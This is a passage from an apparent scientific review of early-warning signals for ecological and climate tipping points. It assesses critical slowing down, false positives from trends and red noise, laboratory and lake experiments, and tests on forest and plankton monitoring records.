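The driver c falls from 0.4 to zero, where the resting state becomes unstable. The system has two variables and therefore two recovery rates, and the slower one normally dominates the autocorrelation. The slower rate is about 0.8 at the start, 2 halfway to the threshold and 10 at 78% of the way, which would usually indicate that the system is becoming more stable. The rate rises because y recovers only through x. If y is too high, x rises and pushes y back down. As x loses its own stability, it responds more strongly to y, so y recovers faster. Over the same stretch, the faster rate drops from about 127 to 10. The two rates then merge and fall to zero together in the last 22% of the approach. In the simulation, the autocorrelation of y fell throughout and that of x rose unevenly.

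Systems that follow the seasons pose a related difficulty because they are never at rest. Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems*, show that measuring how much of a disturbance remains after a year fails as a warning when recovery is fast compared with the seasonal cycle. In their model, a seasonal driver makes the system jump between two states twice a cycle, until the driver becomes too weak and the jumps stop. Even near that point, almost nothing of a disturbance survives a full cycle, so the measure stays close to zero. The timing of the jumps gave a better warning, because they came closer to the driver's seasonal peaks and troughs and became more irregular as it weakened.

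### Slowing down without a threshold

Kefi and colleagues showed that recovery also slows before smooth, reversible changes. Their model of a grazed population, which Boettiger and colleagues reproduce, has no bifurcation, but variance and autocorrelation rise as grazing increases and fall after the steepest part of the change. An analyst who sees only the rise can't distinguish it from the approach to a fold bifurcation.

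The lake model from the first section behaves the same way if recycling responds less steeply to turbidity. With the exponent p at 3 instead of 8, and the other parameters unchanged, the lake has a single stable state at every inflow. Its recovery rate, which is the loss rate minus the slope of the recycling curve, starts near 1 in very clear water, falls to 0.16 at an inflow of about 0.46, and then rises again. At the lowest point, disturbances last six times as long as in clear water, and the variance is six times as large. The lake with p at 8 does have a threshold, but at an inflow of 0.65, just short of the fold, it still recovers at a rate of 0.35, so its warning signal there is weaker than the strongest one from the lake with no threshold.

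Some bifurcations are gradual. A population may shrink smoothly to zero as conditions worsen, or a steady state may give way to tiny cycles that slowly grow (a supercritical Hopf bifurcation). Recovery from disturbances slows before both. Boettiger and colleagues point out that restoring the earlier conditions also restores the steady state, without the hysteresis of a fold.

Warning signals can also appear when no recovery rate changes. *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) analyses non-normal systems, in which one variable can temporarily amplify deviations in another before both die away. If this amplification strengthens, the variance grows with the square of the amplification and correlations last longer, even with no tipping point nearby.

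### Trends and changing shocks

Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, looked for classes of systems that always give a signal. They took 12 ordinary curves of growth and decay, none of which contains a transition, and added each of two kinds of random noise. Standard deviation and autocorrelation both rose in 11 of the 24 combinations. With noise of constant size, both rose for seven curves, which were exactly those that get steeper over time.

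The trend causes these false signals, for the reason given in the previous section. In Jäger and Füllsack's example of quadratic growth, the series climbs from 0 to 1 in 10,000 steps, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no correlation from one step to the next. Near the end, the curve rises by almost 0.1 within each 500-step window, which triples the standard deviation and raises the autocorrelation from zero to about 0.9. All 11 false signals vanished when Jäger and Füllsack subtracted the trend, by any of three methods. Global surface temperature, which has risen along a similar curve, gave a signal in the raw data but none after detrending. False signals from trends are therefore a serious risk in analyses that skip detrending, but they don't count against analyses that include it.

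Detrending does not help if the shocks change. If they double in size, for example, the variance quadruples, as it would if recovery became four times slower. But for the lake with a recovery rate of 1 per month, the autocorrelation stays at 0.37, whereas a fourfold slowing would raise it to 0.78. Comparing variance with autocorrelation therefore reveals the false signal.

The comparison no longer works if the shocks become more persistent, for example if rainy spells that used to last days begin to last weeks. Such shocks are known as red noise. Morr and Boers (2023), in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*, give the formulas. With k for the recovery rate |λ|, θ for the rate at which a shock fades, and s for the strength of the shocks,

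variance = s² / (2kθ(k + θ))

lag-1 autocorrelation = (k·exp(−θΔt) − θ·exp(−kΔt)) / (k − θ)

Swapping k and θ leaves both formulas unchanged. The table applies them to monthly readings of a lake where both rates start at 1 per month.

| What happens | k | θ | Variance (first row = 1) | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Recovery slows | 0.5 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.85 |
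| Shocks last longer | 1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.85 |
| Recovery slows and shocks become briefer | 0.5 | 1.77 | 1 | 0.78 |

A lake that is losing stability and a healthy lake under longer rainy spells show the same changes in variance and autocorrelation. In the last row, a real loss of stability leaves the variance flat and the autocorrelation nearly flat. *Critical Slowing Down in Bifurcating Stochastic Partial Differential Equations with Red Noise* (2025) finds both false and muted signals in models of systems that extend across space. The climate section returns to these problems because the noise in satellite and ocean records also changes over time.

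### What it takes to tell the cases apart

Researchers have several answers to these problems, and each depends on knowledge that the fluctuations of a single series do not supply.

The easiest remedy is to use more indicators. Checking both variance and autocorrelation rules out larger shocks as the explanation for a signal, but not more persistent shocks. If recovery sometimes speeds up before a shift, the analyst also has to know which direction to look for. Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin (2025), in *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment*, trained an algorithm to learn this from examples. They used data from r/place, a Reddit event in which millions of people coloured the pixels of a shared canvas and drawings often replaced one another abruptly. Using 24 variables, the algorithm detected half of the replacements due within 20 minutes, with a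 false positive rate of 3.7%, and did better than any standard indicator they tested. Both slower and faster recovery contributed to its warnings. But the training set held 1.53 million observations of thousands of drawings, and few of the systems people worry about have records of thousands of collapses.

Measuring the driver as well would show that it is accelerating, or that storms are getting worse. To judge whether the acceleration is dangerous, one also needs to know where the hilltop is, which small fluctuations around the valley floor do not show. In Ritchie and Sieber's model, the hilltop is 2 units from the valley floor, so a rise in c of less than 2 is harmless at any speed. A steady rise that never stops causes tipping at any speed above 1, while a total rise of 3 does so only if its top speed exceeds 3.

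Morr and Boers estimate the recovery rate directly, by fitting the red-noise formulas to the autocorrelation at several lags or to the record's whole mix of fast and slow fluctuations. The fit gives two rates, the system's recovery rate and the rate at which shocks fade, but does not identify which is which. For example, a perfect fit would return 0.5 and 1 for both the second and third rows of the table. Morr and Boers therefore assume that shocks fade faster than the system recovers. This is often reasonable in climate science, and it must eventually hold near a fold because recovery slows there. If the assumption is wrong, a change in the weather will again look like a loss of stability.

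Hobden and colleagues try to identify the type of bifurcation. They fit a vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from the previous values of all of them, and calculate every recovery rate from the fitted coefficients. In the system with a fast and a slow variable, this revealed the decline in the faster rate long before the threshold. The method needs a separate record of each important variable. It also has more coefficients to estimate (four instead of one for two variables), so it needs more data for the same precision. Their windows for that system held 1,000 points. The method still assumes that shocks are small and the driver changes slowly.

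According to Boettiger and colleagues, researchers must establish that a system has a fold before they can use slowing down as a warning. In a simple laboratory system, they can do this by changing the conditions and watching what happens, but this is impractical in most natural systems.

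## Experiments that pushed living systems to collapse

In a laboratory, researchers can locate a threshold before they look for warnings of it. They can keep many copies of the same population, push some towards collapse, leave others alone, and count how often a signal appears in each group. The organisms breed fast, so a collapse that might take decades in a fishery takes days or months.

### Yeast near a known threshold

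Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, grew yeast on sucrose. The cells break the sugar down outside their walls, so each cell lives partly on what its neighbours release, and growth per cell is about 40% faster at intermediate densities than at low ones. Every day the researchers moved 1 part in 750 of each culture to fresh medium, which has the same effect as a high death rate. Sparse cultures could not make up the daily loss and died out, while denser ones settled at a steady density.

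Dai and colleagues started cultures at many densities under eight dilution factors and located the steady density and the critical density below which a population dies out. These are the valley floor and the hilltop of the earlier sections. Both existed at dilution factors from about 500 to 1,600, and they moved closer together as dilution increased, as expected before a fold. The exact threshold was harder to find, because close to it noise obscures the measurements more and it takes longer to see whether a population is stable. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* (2018) describes a later yeast experiment in which a population survived at a dilution factor of 1,400 and died out at 1,600. Fitting a model to the data gave an estimated threshold of about 1,505.

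To look for signals, Dai and colleagues let at least 46 replicate populations settle at each dilution factor and followed them for five days. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, began to rise substantially at a dilution factor of about 1,000 and eventually more than quadrupled. The standard deviation a little more than doubled, so the fall in average density contributed about as much to the rise as the larger fluctuations did. The autocorrelation time, which in theory equals the recovery time, grew from less than 2 days to more than a week at dilution factors above 1,200. For daily readings, that corresponds to a lag-1 autocorrelation rising from below 0.61 to above 0.87. Skewness did not change systematically, and simulations suggested that this many populations were too few to detect a change. A reanalysis in *Systematic analysis and optimization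 of early warning signals for critical transitions* (2023) reproduced the trends using data from the same cultures, so it checks the calculations but does not independently replicate the experiment.

Dai and colleagues also exposed some populations to a one-day shock of 30 grams of salt per litre. Populations under light dilution recovered, but those under heavier dilution died out. The highest dilution factor in this test was 825, whereas the coefficient of variation rose clearly only from about 1,000. The basin of attraction had therefore shrunk enough for the shock to be fatal before the coefficient of variation clearly rose.

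This is the best evidence that slowing down occurs in a living system with a fold, because the researchers had mapped the fold themselves. But they did not forecast anything, since they kept each culture at a fixed dilution factor and calculated the indicators from differences among dozens of replicate cultures. Someone who monitors a single lake has no replicates and must use a long record of that lake.

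### When a second driver changes

Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015), in *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, used the same kind of yeast to test whether the choice of driver matters. Variation and autocorrelation rose before collapse whether they slowly raised the death rate or slowly reduced the nutrients, but the signals did not work equally well in both cases. When they changed both drivers together, the signals could contradict the actual danger. Using slow recovery as a warning assumes that the recovery rate and the size of the basin of attraction shrink together, which was no longer guaranteed here.

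The fold equation gives an idea of how this can happen. In dx/dt = m − x², the recovery rate is 2√m, and so is the distance from the valley floor to the hilltop, so a measurement of one gives the other. Now suppose that a second driver speeds up all gains and losses by a factor g:

dx/dt = g(m − x²)

The distance is still 2√m, but the recovery rate is now 2g√m. If m falls from 1 to 0.25 while g triples from 1 to 3, the distance halves from 2 to 1, but the recovery rate rises from 2 to 3. An analyst who measured only recovery would conclude that the system had become safer. This equation doesn't describe the yeast experiment exactly, but the same mistake is a risk wherever several conditions change at once, as they usually do outside a laboratory.

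### Water fleas and cyanobacteria

Drake and Griffen (2010) ran the first of these population experiments on the water flea *Daphnia magna* and reported it in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*. They gave some populations less and less food and kept conditions constant for others. All four of their indicators showed signs of the approaching threshold, as early as 110 days (about 8 generations) before the populations reached it. The populations in constant conditions did not show these patterns.

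The control populations were also needed to interpret the signal. When Drake and Griffen repeated the analysis with only the declining populations, changes from before the food reduction, when the populations had not yet settled, interfered with the result. A monitoring programme that begins after conditions have started to worsen would have the same problem.

Dai and colleagues object that the water fleas probably did not go through a fold. The flea population seems to have shrunk smoothly to zero at a transcritical bifurcation, the point where a population can no longer replace itself. Slowing down is expected there too (see the previous section), so the experiment supports the theory of slowing down but does not show that the signal identifies abrupt collapses.

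Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, measured recovery directly. They grew cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis, under increasingly strong light. A dense culture shades itself, but too much light harms a thin one, so the population collapses beyond a critical light level. They disturbed the culture slightly and found that it took longer to recover as the light approached that level. Autocorrelation in the culture's small fluctuations also rose. They took the critical light level from a model rather than an experiment.

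A later experiment on light-stressed cyanobacteria, *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population*, confirmed that such cultures can have two stable states with hysteresis between them. The cyanobacteria also adapted physiologically to strong light during the experiment. Such adaptation can move the threshold, in which case a trend in recovery no longer measures the approach to a fixed threshold.

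Tests of warming have been less direct. In *Early warning signals detect critical impacts of experimental warming*, Jarvis, McCann and colleagues (2016) found slowing down near a critical temperature in a model based on measured growth rates, rather than in the populations' actual fluctuations.

### False alarms among the controls

Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, used control populations to count false positives. They kept *Didinium nasutum*, a single-celled predator, in small tubes and fed it about 300 *Paramecium* a day. They held the food supply constant in some tubes and reduced it to zero over 10, 15 or 20 days in the others. Each day they took a tenth of the liquid, counted the predators in it and measured their width.

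They used Drake and Griffen's method to combine several indicators into one index. The method takes each indicator, subtracts its average so far, divides by its standard deviation so far, and adds up the results. The index gives a warning when it exceeds its own average so far by a chosen number of standard deviations.

With a threshold of one standard deviation, warnings came up to 16 days before the populations crossed the point of decline, but more than 50% of the controls also triggered warnings. Raising the threshold to two standard deviations cut the false-positive rate to about 10%. At that threshold, the best indices detected up to 65% of the collapses, some of them 10 or 11 days ahead, or about 20 generations for this predator.

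These rates come from 10 control populations and 16 that collapsed. A false-positive rate of 10% means one false alarm among the ten controls, and its 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to about 45%. Clements and Ozgul had also excluded ten populations with declining food because their estimated growth rates didn't clearly cross the threshold, and one control because its growth rate appeared to cross it. They tested 127 combinations of seven indicators and published the rates for the combinations that did best on these same data, so the rates would probably be worse in new populations. They call the result preliminary and add that a fixed threshold of two standard deviations is untenable for long records, because even a stable population will eventually exceed it by chance.

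The most reliable index combined the coefficient of variation in the predators' numbers with the mean and spread of their body size. Body size helped because hungry predators shrink before they die out, so it reflects the food shortage rather than slow recovery. To use it, an analyst must know what is harming the population and how individuals respond. This loses some of the original appeal of early-warning signals, which was that they could be used without knowing the mechanism.

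The controls gave stronger evidence against early-warning signals in *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, a 2025 analysis of an earlier experiment with water fleas and a gut parasite. The experimenters kept four populations at 10°C, too cold for the parasite to spread, and warmed four others by half a degree every 15 days. Their model predicted that an epidemic could begin at 12°C, which the warmed populations reached on day 60. In the first 60 days, variance rose significantly in two of the four warmed populations and one of the four controls. The average number of infections rose significantly in one warmed population and one control. The researchers could not calculate autocorrelation because too many readings were zero.

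Sampling was part of the problem. The experimenters tested 12 animals from each population every three days and, before day 60, never found more than two infected in a control sample or five in a warmed one. A change from no infections to one was enough to create a trend. The researchers also simulated 1,000 warmed and 1,000 control populations and counted every infection. Even with complete counts, a warmed population had a stronger upward trend in variance than a control in at most 63% of random pairings, compared with 50% by chance. When they added the experiment's sampling to the simulations, the figure fell to 46%. More frequent and larger samples might have helped, but even those could not have reliably separated the two groups within 60 days.

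### How much time a warning leaves

A genuine warning signal can still come too late. Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, filmed 30 small dishes of *Paramecium* every three hours with a camera and microscope on a robotic gantry. Ten dishes were controls, ten received a copper dose that increased daily, and ten received five predatory flatworms each. The team defined collapse as a fall to below 10% of the earlier population, and the copper-treated populations collapsed after an average of 121 hours, or a little over five generations.

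| Change in the polluted populations | Hours after pollution began | Hours before collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming slows | 73 | 48 |
| Bodies shorten | 91 | 30 |
| Coefficient of variation in numbers rises | 95 | 26 |
| Numbers fall below the controls | 111 | 10 |
| Collapse | 121 | 0 |

The standard signal therefore appeared only about one generation before collapse, and about one generation after the animals had begun to swim more slowly. It was one of three standard indicators that Cerini and colleagues tested. A second statistical method put the changes in speed and length closer together, but in the same order. All the timings in the table except that of the collapse depend on comparison with the controls, because they mark when the polluted populations became statistically distinguishable from them.

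In the dishes with flatworms, prey numbers began to fall as soon as the predators arrived. Speed and body length showed no clear change, and neither did the standard indicators as a group, although the coefficient of variation was above the controls from the start. The general lack of warning fits the theory, because the driver jumped instead of changing slowly. Cerini and colleagues excluded two of these dishes, in which the population survived, and one control that collapsed for unknown reasons. Excluding them makes sense in a study of what precedes collapse, but anyone using the signals in the field would have to deal with such cases.

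The lead times in these experiments range from 1 to 20 generations, but the organisms, stressors, indicators and definitions of collapse differed, so none of them is a general estimate of how much warning to expect. A warning is useful for prevention only if it comes early enough for a response to work. In Drake and Griffen's water flea experiment, eight generations lasted over three months, while one generation of *Paramecium* lasted about a day.

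### Two experiments on whole lakes

Laboratory conditions make the signals easier to detect. The researchers chose the driver, knew that it would cause a collapse, and kept most other conditions steady, so they could look for a trend in the right variable over the right period. They also took many samples during the change. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes see the experiments as support for the theory but consider the step to working forecasts incomplete. Whole-lake experiments lack some of the laboratory's advantages because weather varies and many species interact, but the researchers still control the driver.

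*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years. These fish eat the smaller fish that feed on water fleas, so adding enough of them can reorganise the whole food web. The team also monitored a neighbouring lake without added predators as a reference. In the manipulated lake, warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web completed its transition. Both lakes had the same weather, so weather alone is unlikely to have caused the signals.

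However, the signals appeared while the food web was already reorganising, so they gave a year's notice before the transition ended, but not necessarily before it became hard to stop. The experiment also had only one manipulated lake and one reference lake, so it cannot give a false-positive rate. It does show that the signals can be detected amid an ecosystem's ordinary variability, at least by researchers who sample it intensively and know that a transition is coming.

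Michael Pace and colleagues went further in 2017 by acting on a warning. They gradually added nutrients to a lake to bring on a bloom of cyanobacteria, and monitored indicators such as variance and autocorrelation. When the indicators passed warning limits set beforehand, they stopped adding nutrients. Algal pigments, oxygen saturation and acidity soon returned to levels similar to those in a lake that had received no nutrients. They kept adding nutrients to a third lake, which developed a large bloom.

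This is a rare case in which people responded to an early-warning signal in time to reverse the change. The researchers fixed the limits in advance, so they could not adjust them to fit the outcome. But the experiment does not show that the lake was close to a fold. The lake recovered quickly, without nutrients having to fall far below their original level, which suggests that it had not crossed into a self-sustaining turbid state. Stopping the nutrients a little earlier or later might have worked just as well, and one lake is not enough to tell how much the timing of the warning mattered.

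Pace and colleagues could also cut off the nutrients completely and immediately. A water authority would have to persuade farmers and towns to change what they do, and phosphorus already in the soil and sediment would keep reaching the water for years. Pace and colleagues thought it safer to keep excess nutrients out of lakes than to wait for a warning.

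## Lakes and forests: tests on monitoring records

Researchers and public agencies have monitored lakes and forests for decades, mostly for purposes other than early warning. Nobody controlled the driver or knew beforehand whether a shift was coming. Many studies start from a known collapse and look for signals in the years before it. These studies can find a signal before a collapse, but they can't show how often the same signal appears when no collapse follows. Measuring that requires records from lakes and forests that did not change, and the broadest studies that include such records report poor results.

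### Signals before known collapses

The mud on a lake bed preserves the shells of diatoms, which are single-celled algae, so a sediment core shows which species lived in the water over time. Wang and colleagues studied diatoms from Lake Erhai in China and concluded in 2012 that the community had shifted abruptly around 2001, after 10 to 30 years of flickering. Even ten years' notice would have given a water authority time to reduce the inflow of nutrients.

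In *Diatom flickering prior to regime shift*, Carstensen, Telford and Birks (2013) argued that this result may reflect how Wang and colleagues processed the data more than the diatoms themselves. They accepted that flickering may occur in some sediment records but doubted that it did in this one. Wang, Dearing and colleagues (2013) responded in the same issue of *Nature*, in *Wang et al. reply*.

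Sediment is difficult to analyse in this way. Slices of equal thickness rarely cover equal numbers of years, and filling the gaps by interpolation makes neighbouring values more alike, which raises the autocorrelation. Newer mud also compresses the older layers, so older slices tend to average over more years and show smaller fluctuations. Variance can therefore appear to rise towards the present even if the lake's behaviour has not changed. The Erhai record is weak evidence that flickering gives a warning, because it comes from a single lake and its analysis is disputed.

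*Reduced resilience as an early warning signal of forest mortality* (Liu et al., 2019) used satellite records of Californian forests. Resilience often fell before the forest lost any greenness, and 6 to 19 months before the trees died. The signal also tracked differences in mortality from place to place and over time, which makes this stronger evidence than a single collapse. But the relation between signal and mortality differed between tree species, so a forester would need to calibrate it for each one. The lead time also doesn't show how many forests gave the same signal and survived.

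### Nine lakes, with and without transitions

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the signals on plankton records from nine lakes in Asia, Europe and North America. They treated phytoplankton (floating algae) and zooplankton (small drifting animals) separately, which gave 18 groups to classify.

The study fitted a smooth curve to each plankton group's yearly density, first against time and then against an index of water temperature, nitrate and phosphorus. Each curve could break at one point if that improved the fit. A break in the plot against time means that the plankton changed abruptly, and a matching break in the plot against the index means that a small change in conditions was enough to cause it. For a critical transition, the study also required the densities to form two distinct clusters, and it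 looked for hysteresis, in which the same conditions occur with either of two densities.

Only four of the 18 groups met these criteria: the phytoplankton of Lake Kinneret and Lake Washington, and the zooplankton of Lake Kasumigaura and Lake Monona. The zooplankton of Lake Washington also changed abruptly, but not in a way that suggested a fold. Lake Mendota had no critical transition in either group, although earlier research had reported a regime shift there.

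O'Brien and colleagues call these classifications a best guess. Hysteresis is visible only if conditions have at least partly reversed, so a lake whose nutrients only rose could have passed a fold without meeting the criteria. The count of four may therefore be too low. It may also be too high, because a steep but reversible response can look much like a fold.

They then divided the plankton into genera, which gave 44 series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. They cut the records off before any shift, or removed the last 15% if the lake had none. The remaining records covered between 9 and 30 years, with a median of 17. They applied three types of method:

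- Univariate indicators, such as autocorrelation and variance, use one genus at a time.
- Multivariate indicators combine all the genera in a group.
- EWSNet, a neural network trained on simulated series, estimates the probability of a critical transition from one series.

Multivariate indicators with expanding windows did best, correctly classifying an estimated 59% of monthly data and 71% of yearly data. Univariate indicators with expanding windows came close, at 57% and 67%. But the 95% credible intervals of all four figures include 50%, the accuracy expected by chance. Univariate indicators with rolling windows, the procedure most studies follow, scored only 29% on yearly data. EWSNet scored about 41% on both monthly and yearly data.

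A method can get a high overall score without detecting any transitions. One that never gave a warning would classify 242 of the 286 series correctly. The table therefore lists hits and false alarms separately for both versions of EWSNet and for the indicator with the best balance between them across all the data.

| Method | Hits, monthly data | False alarms, monthly data | Hits, yearly data | False alarms, yearly data |
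|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, original data | 92% | 80% | 88% | 94% |
| EWSNet, data rescaled to a common range | 12% | 23% | 8% | 3% |
| Best multivariate indicator | 62% | 51% | 70% | 48% |

EWSNet either detected almost every transition or avoided most false alarms, depending on how the researchers scaled the data, but it never did both. At the monthly rates in the first row, it would give about 40 correct warnings and 194 false ones across the 286 series. About 17% of its warnings would be right, barely more than the 15% expected from picking series at random. The best multivariate indicator detected about two thirds of the transitions but also gave a warning for about half of the series without a transition.

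O'Brien and colleagues tried 16 combinations of methods for removing trends and seasonal cycles, and kept whichever gave the most correct predictions in the lakes with transitions, which favoured the indicators. A manager who had to choose a method before knowing the outcome would probably do worse.

In other respects, the test was unfavorable to the methods. EWSNet's developers recommend adjusting it to the system in question, but the researchers left it unadjusted to see how it would perform that way. They also tested every genus, although theory predicts that only some species slow down noticeably before a transition. They counted warnings as false alarms if they preceded another kind of abrupt shift, such as the one in Lake Washington's zooplankton. The 44 series come from only four transitions, so they are not independent cases.

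The records were also short. With 17 yearly readings, a window covering half the record holds only eight or nine, far below the 30 to 50 that Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend. Seventeen years of monthly data give about 200 readings, which was also too few to show a clear trend in the simulations by Chen and colleagues described earlier. The poor results may therefore be due as much to the data as to the theory. But the nine lakes, with decades of regular sampling, are better documented than most, so a method that needs more data will seldom help a lake manager.

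Records can also lack the exact date of a collapse. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, some signals came several weeks before a detectable change in a hive's temperature. However, the researchers did not know exactly when each colony died, so they could not tell how long before a colony's death a warning would come.

### Dead forests and their living neighbours

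Knecht and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Realities, Simple Signals?*, tested early-warning signals worldwide on forests that died in droughts and heat waves. Their review of earlier work found that most attempts to predict such deaths had used tree rings, and that satellite studies seldom checked the signals against forests that survived. As of October 2026, the preprint's public review has closed, but no final version appears to have been published.

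The study paired each place where trees had died with a control site less than 10 km away (3.2 km on average). Each control was chosen so that its satellite record was as similar as possible to that of the paired site before the year of the deaths and as different as possible during it. The study then calculated autocorrelation, variance and several other indicators from satellite readings taken every two weeks, and measured their trends with Kendall's tau over periods from one year to the whole record.

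Averaged over these periods, autocorrelation in greenness rose significantly before the deaths at only about 42% of the sites. None of the indicators reliably distinguished the dying forests from the controls. Knecht and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model to predict tau from the analysis settings, the climate and the characteristics of each event. The best predictors were the number of years over which they measured the trend and the length of the rolling window. The event and the climate should have mattered most if the indicators had tracked the condition of the forest. The forest's resistance to the drought and its recovery rate were less consistent predictors.

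The forests could have given a weak signal even if the settings had a large effect on the results. The comparison with the controls is more important evidence on whether they did, and its meaning was later disputed.

### Does a missing signal count as a failure?

Two anonymous referees argued that Knecht and colleagues had tested the theory on events it does not cover. Critical slowing down requires a slow driver, but a drought or heat wave can kill a forest quickly, whether or not the forest was already losing stability. In the first version of the preprint, Knecht and colleagues had treated the forest deaths as bifurcations, an assumption both referees rejected. The referees reasoned that the absence of a signal is not a failure of the method if no signal is expected.

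They also objected to treating the indicators as predictors of events. A rising tau suggests that a forest is losing stability, but it doesn't show how stable the forest was at first, how close it is to a threshold or when a drought will come. One referee said the name "early warning signal" encourages people to expect too much.

The second referee also questioned the controls. A control site may have lost as much resilience as the neighbouring site that died, and survived only because no disturbance was strong enough to kill it. Or the site that died may not have weakened gradually beforehand. In either case, the indicators could be working properly and still show no difference between the two sites.

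In March 2026, *Response to Reviewer 1* and *Reply to Reviewer 2* withdrew the claim that the deaths were simply bifurcations and described drought as the final trigger in a forest already weakened by earlier stress. They no longer presented the test as an attempt to predict when trees would die. Since droughts usually cover areas much larger than the distance between paired sites, they assumed that both sites had experienced the same drought. The site where trees died should then have been more vulnerable, and the indicators should have shown this beforehand.

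They also pointed out that they had tested more than critical slowing down. *Flickering as an early warning signal* argues that indicators of slowing down should fail in very noisy conditions, where flickering may be visible instead. The forest study therefore included skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme readings are), which may rise when a system flickers, but neither worked. Perhaps neither was ever likely to, because a dead stand takes decades to regrow and can hardly flicker within a satellite record that began around 2000.

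The referees are right about the theory. If a forest was stable until an exceptional drought killed it, its death isn't evidence for or against the claim that recovery slows near a fold. But a forester doesn't know in advance what kind of shift is coming, so a method that works only for slow weakening will still miss some deaths in practice. The revised question is whether the indicators can identify the more vulnerable of two neighbouring forests, which is a fair test of their practical value.

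The study's design does not fully answer this concern. The paper acknowledges that it could not account for differences in species, roots or local climate. A stand on thin soil may always have been more vulnerable, and it could die first without any decline beforehand. Tau would not detect this because it measures change, not the starting level. The choice of controls may also have hidden a real difference. Two sites with very similar records before the drought are likely to have similar autocorrelation and variance, although how much this matters depends on which features of the records were used for matching.

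The satellite measure is another weakness. The study used a greenness index, which has fine spatial resolution and comes from a single sensor. According to *Reply to Reviewer 2*, Smith and Boers had earlier found that autocorrelation and variance reflected a forest's recovery rate well when calculated from vegetation optical depth, a microwave measure related to the water in plants, but not from this greenness index. The forest study is therefore good evidence against using standard indicators calculated from greenness to find vulnerable forests, but it provides little evidence about critical slowing down itself.

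The referees' defence is weaker against the lake study, since O'Brien and colleagues tried to separate the transitions for which theory predicts a signal. Most indicators still detected only about half of them. Short records or unsuitable genera may explain this, but if researchers can always find such an explanation afterwards, no monitoring record could ever count against the method. To avoid this, they would have to establish before the analysis that the system has a fold, its driver changes slowly and the record is long enough. The yeast experiments came close to meeting these conditions, but few lakes or forests do.

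### Ranking forests by resilience

Even if the indicators cannot predict when a forest will die, they might still identify the places that recover most slowly, so that foresters can inspect those first. *Emerging signals of declining forest resilience under climate change* (Forzieri, Dakos and colleagues, 2022) compared forests worldwide by calculating the autocorrelation of a vegetation index from 2000 to 2020 in squares about 5 km across. It used a machine-learning model to estimate and subtract the effect of changes in how persistent the weather was.

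Autocorrelation rose on average in tropical, temperate and arid forests, which suggests they lost resilience, and fell in the cold boreal forests of the far north. The changes were small. In tropical forests, the average rise was about 0.0016 a year, or 0.03 over two decades. By comparison, autocorrelation was 0.21 in managed forests and 0.13 in intact forests with a similar climate.

Forzieri and colleagues then checked whether rising autocorrelation had preceded abrupt declines in vegetation. They paired each intact forest square that declined with a neighbouring one that did not, and compared their autocorrelation trends in the years before the decline. Across all intact forests, squares with rising autocorrelation were more likely to have declined, and the link was stronger for more severe declines. Boreal forests accounted for most of this result, particularly parts of central Russia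 and western Canada where resilience had fallen. There was no significant link in tropical forests, perhaps because fires and droughts there are too sudden. The referees later gave essentially the same explanation for the missing signals in the worldwide test.

The study claims that about 23% of intact forests have already reached a critical threshold and are still losing resilience. Forzieri and colleagues set the threshold at the level of autocorrelation that other forests had in the year before an abrupt decline, and used a statistical model to extend it to the rest of the world. They say that reaching this threshold is not enough to cause a regime shift. Tropical forests account for 93% of the plant productivity that they consider at risk, so the claim depends mainly on the tropics, where rising autocorrelation had not been linked to later declines.

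Comparing autocorrelation between different kinds of forest is also risky. The same study found that forests used to dry conditions could reach higher autocorrelation before they declined than humid or cold ones, so ranking forests by autocorrelation alone would exaggerate the danger to dry forests. Comparing neighbouring forests of the same type avoids much of this problem, but the worldwide drought study found no useful signal in those comparisons.

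Different studies also produce different maps of resilience loss. *Reply to Reviewer 2* cites a 2025 comparison by Runge and colleagues, in which studies of land vegetation agreed on less than 30% of the spatial pattern. A forester deciding where to inspect trees might therefore choose quite different places depending on the map.

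## Climate: ancient shifts and the Atlantic overturning circulation

Ice cores and sea-floor mud record many abrupt climate shifts, so researchers can test early-warning signals on past changes. In 2008, Dakos and colleagues analysed reconstructions of eight ancient shifts and found that autocorrelation rose before them. One was the end of "greenhouse" Earth about 34 million years ago, when a tropical climate gave way to an icehouse. According to *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010), the data from before that shift predict it very well. But the analysts already knew when it had happened, and all eight records ended in a shift, so there was no comparison with stable periods.

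The results also depend on the record and the method. In *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*, Lenton, Livina and colleagues (2012) re-examined three records from the end of the last ice age, varying the window length and the way they removed the trend. They reported robust slowing before the abrupt warming that ended the Younger Dryas cold spell about 11,700 years ago.

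Flickering may give a longer lead time. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* describes a core that covers the ends of two wet periods in Africa, roughly 6,000 and 379,000 years ago. In both cases, extreme events lasting 20 to 80 years began to recur more than a thousand years before the lasting change. This flickering makes it hard to say when the climate tipped, so the lead time is approximate.

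### The abrupt warmings of the last ice age

The Dansgaard–Oeschger events offer a better test because they happened more than 20 times during the last ice age. Each time, Greenland warmed within about 60 years, stayed mild for centuries, and then cooled almost as quickly as it had warmed. Many researchers link these swings to an Atlantic current system that switched between a strong and a weak state.

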